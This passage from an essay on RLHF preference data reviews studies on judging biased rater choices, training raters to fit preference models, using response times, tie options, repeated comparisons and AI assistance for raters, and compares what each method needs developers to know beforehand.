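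*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 people compare two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. When the prompt encouraged personalisation, they preferred the plain answer 49.3% of the time and the personalised one 34.6%. Overall, AI judges and reward models chose the personalised answers substantially more often than the users did, and a direct AI judge predicted users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. If developers asked such a judge which human choices looked biased, it could easily flag people for disliking an answer that brought up their private life.

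A strong judge that can solve the Linda problem can flag the wrong choice simply because it knows the right one, and developers could then ask it for the answer instead of using raters. The method would be most useful where a judge can recognise a bad reason for choosing without knowing which answer is better, an ability that multiple-choice questions with known answers do not test.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. This defence works well for the Linda problem but is much weaker for a choice between a kind reply and a frank one, where no experiment has established the correct answer.

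### Teaching raters the model

Changing how raters choose can also help a reward learner fit its data better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to choose in the way a learner assumes. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van typically loses a point for each move, gains 50 points at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. They then compared pairs of short drives, and the researchers tried to steer them towards preferring either the drive with the higher score so far or the one with less regret, meaning the one that gives up less of the best possible total.

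The study used three methods. The first showed participants each drive's score or regret. The second taught them to calculate the score or regret themselves and corrected their practice choices. The third changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

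| Method | Rule | Control group | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Score | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Score | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Score | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the number had a large effect, but it requires the developers to know the reward already. Training is more practical. Training in the score rule carried over to a new game, but training in the regret rule did not, perhaps because regret was tiring to calculate or because untrained people already followed that rule 73% of the time. Rewording the question moved choices by about ten points for one rule and not at all for the other. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to favour a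 third rule significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

These figures call for some caution because the training and wording experiments had nine or ten people in each group, and the significance tests treated each person's 50 or so choices as independent. In the wording experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention, so the results describe people who understood the game unusually well.

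Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions leave a person's underlying reward alone and change only how she turns it into a choice. This is their reply to the objection that the interventions change people's preferences instead of revealing them. They also argue that the interventions didn't merely teach people more about how the game scores points, because then one group's choices should have fitted both rules best, and no group's did.

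The reply is convincing for the game, where everyone learned the same scoring and the researchers could check choices against it. Even there, the participants did not fully accept what they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), average agreement was 6.3 among those trained in the regret rule but 4.2 among those trained in the score rule, who had been told to ignore where the van might end up later. The score-trained group's choices fitted the score rule better than the control group's, but a reward model trained on them led to good driving less often, so closer agreement with a model of choice does not guarantee a better reward. The researchers attribute the worse result to gaps in what choices based on the score can reveal.

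Chatbot answers have no known scoring to check labels against. If a rater has no settled view of whether candour matters more than kindness, a question about candour may shape both the view they form and the answer they give. Leaving the question unchanged does not avoid the problem, though. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed that an AI system would learn from them. Coyne adds that published RLHF projects word their instructions very differently and often give only partial reasons or none. A developer who asks "Which answer contains fewer errors?" at least states which standard the label should meet.

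### How long a choice took

A click takes time, and software can record it at almost no cost. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A rater accumulates noisy evidence about two answers until the total reaches a threshold on one side or the other, and then she clicks. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to v, the gap in utility. With thresholds at +1 and −1,

P(picks the better answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)) and average time = tanh(v)/v

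The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2. The second provides information that is missing from the choices. When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the probability of choosing the better answer only rises from 98% to almost 100%, but the average time nearly halves, from 0.48 to 0.25. If we count choices as +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly v.

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) built a training loss on this relation. They proved that for simple reward functions, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but much more slowly when response times are included. Their experiments, including those on pairs of images, simulated the response times with the model that the theory assumes.

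Response times might also reveal average utility when raters differ, which choices alone cannot do. In the earlier proof, two populations split evenly over an answer. Its supporters felt more strongly in the first population (a gap of 3 against 1), and its opponents did in the second. By the formula above, people with a gap of 3 take 0.33 on average and people with a gap of 1 take 0.76, so the quick choices favour the answer in the first population and oppose it in the second. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, used this idea in a method that gives quick choices more weight. They proved that it converges on the average utility even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* reaches a similar conclusion about adapting a reward model to new kinds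 of rater.

The method of Echenique and colleagues assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A more careful rater, with thresholds at +2 and −2, would take 1.93 time units on average to choose when the gap is 1. An indifferent rater with the ordinary threshold takes only 1.0, so the method would badly underestimate how much the careful rater cares. The method was also tested on real data from 98 people who chose between money now and more money later, a task with no long text to read. Its estimate pointed within about 4 degrees of the target, compared with 6.5 degrees for the Bradley–Terry estimate, so both were close.

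So far, the evidence on response times for text is discouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranked each rater's comparisons from quickest to slowest and trained the reward model to give quicker choices larger reward gaps. With simulated times, this matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. On the MultiPref data, real response times were not a useful signal, even after grouping texts by length. Raters there also had to explain and grade their choices, which may have obscured the time they spent deciding. Using agreement among each pair's four raters to measure preference strength instead raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points.

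Even perfectly measured response times would not correct a bias. If a confident tone makes an answer look better, it adds to the drift toward that answer, and the rater chooses sooner. A rater who misses a hidden error may choose the flawed answer very quickly, and a learner based on this theory would interpret her speed as a strong preference.

### Ties and second attempts

Raters who are forced to choose between responses they like equally will pick at random, so many projects let them decline. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has an option for pairs in which neither response is valid, but reserves it for egregious failures. It also asks raters to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separates "tie" from "both bad / cannot judge", and tells raters to consider length and fluency only when two answers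 are otherwise equal. These are examples of practice and don't show that the extra options improve a reward model.

The benefit of letting raters answer "tie" or "can't tell" depends on how developers use those answers. Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discard "can't tell". Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. If developers drop the ties, A gets 67% of the remaining votes and the fitted reward gap is 0.69. If they count each tie as half a vote for each side, A gets 60% and the gap is 0.41. Dropping ties therefore exaggerates small differences, because it discards the answers that most clearly indicate a small difference.

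A separate "cannot judge" option could help when a hidden flaw makes answers hard to compare, but only if the rater notices that she can't judge them. If a fluent answer has persuaded her, she will not choose that option.

Repeating some comparisons is another way to check labels, and it adds only modest work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used repeats for about 7% of its judgements and, based on the results, tested its models only on the 291 pairs labelled "much better". This removes unstable labels without classifying any rater as unreliable, unlike the filter on inconsistent raters that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. The remaining pairs are presumably easier, so accuracy on them is a weaker guide to accuracy on close calls.

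### Help from an AI system

Raters who miss errors might do better with an assistant that finds them, but they may also follow the assistant when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined this on 122 questions about which the AI system had low confidence. Seeing the system's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had answered correctly. There was no significant gain on the questions it had answered wrongly, and people still adopted its suggestion on those 61% of the time.

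The kind of help raters get seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. Showing raters two model outputs with opposing verdicts seemed to reduce this effect. This fits the idea that people defer to a single verdict but have to think when two verdicts conflict.

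For preference data, misplaced trust has an extra cost, because raters who use the same assistant can all come to share its mistakes.

### What each method must know beforehand

These methods differ most in how much developers have to know before they start. The last column applies each method to the earlier example of the overvalued confident answer.

| Method | What developers must know or assume | Likely effect on the taste for confidence |
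|---|---|---|
| β for each label | A judge that recognises biased choices, plus examples with known answers to set k and θ | Reverses the ranking if biased choices get less than about 60% of the β of the others |
| Training raters | The rule they should follow | Reduces it if the rule excludes tone and raters can apply it |
| New question | The standard the label should meet | Unknown |
| Response times | How thresholds and reading times vary | None, or an increase if tone speeds up the choice |
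| Tie option | How to count a tie | Little, since persuaded raters see no tie |
| Repeated items | That raters do not simply remember their first choice | None |
| AI assistance | When the assistant is reliable | A reduction if it finds the errors, an increase if it shares the taste |

Researchers can record response times, allow ties and repeat items without judging which answer is better, but these methods leave this bias largely intact. So do distributional reward models, which need only the labels. Every method that could remove the bias requires someone to decide first what should count as a good reason for choosing an answer.
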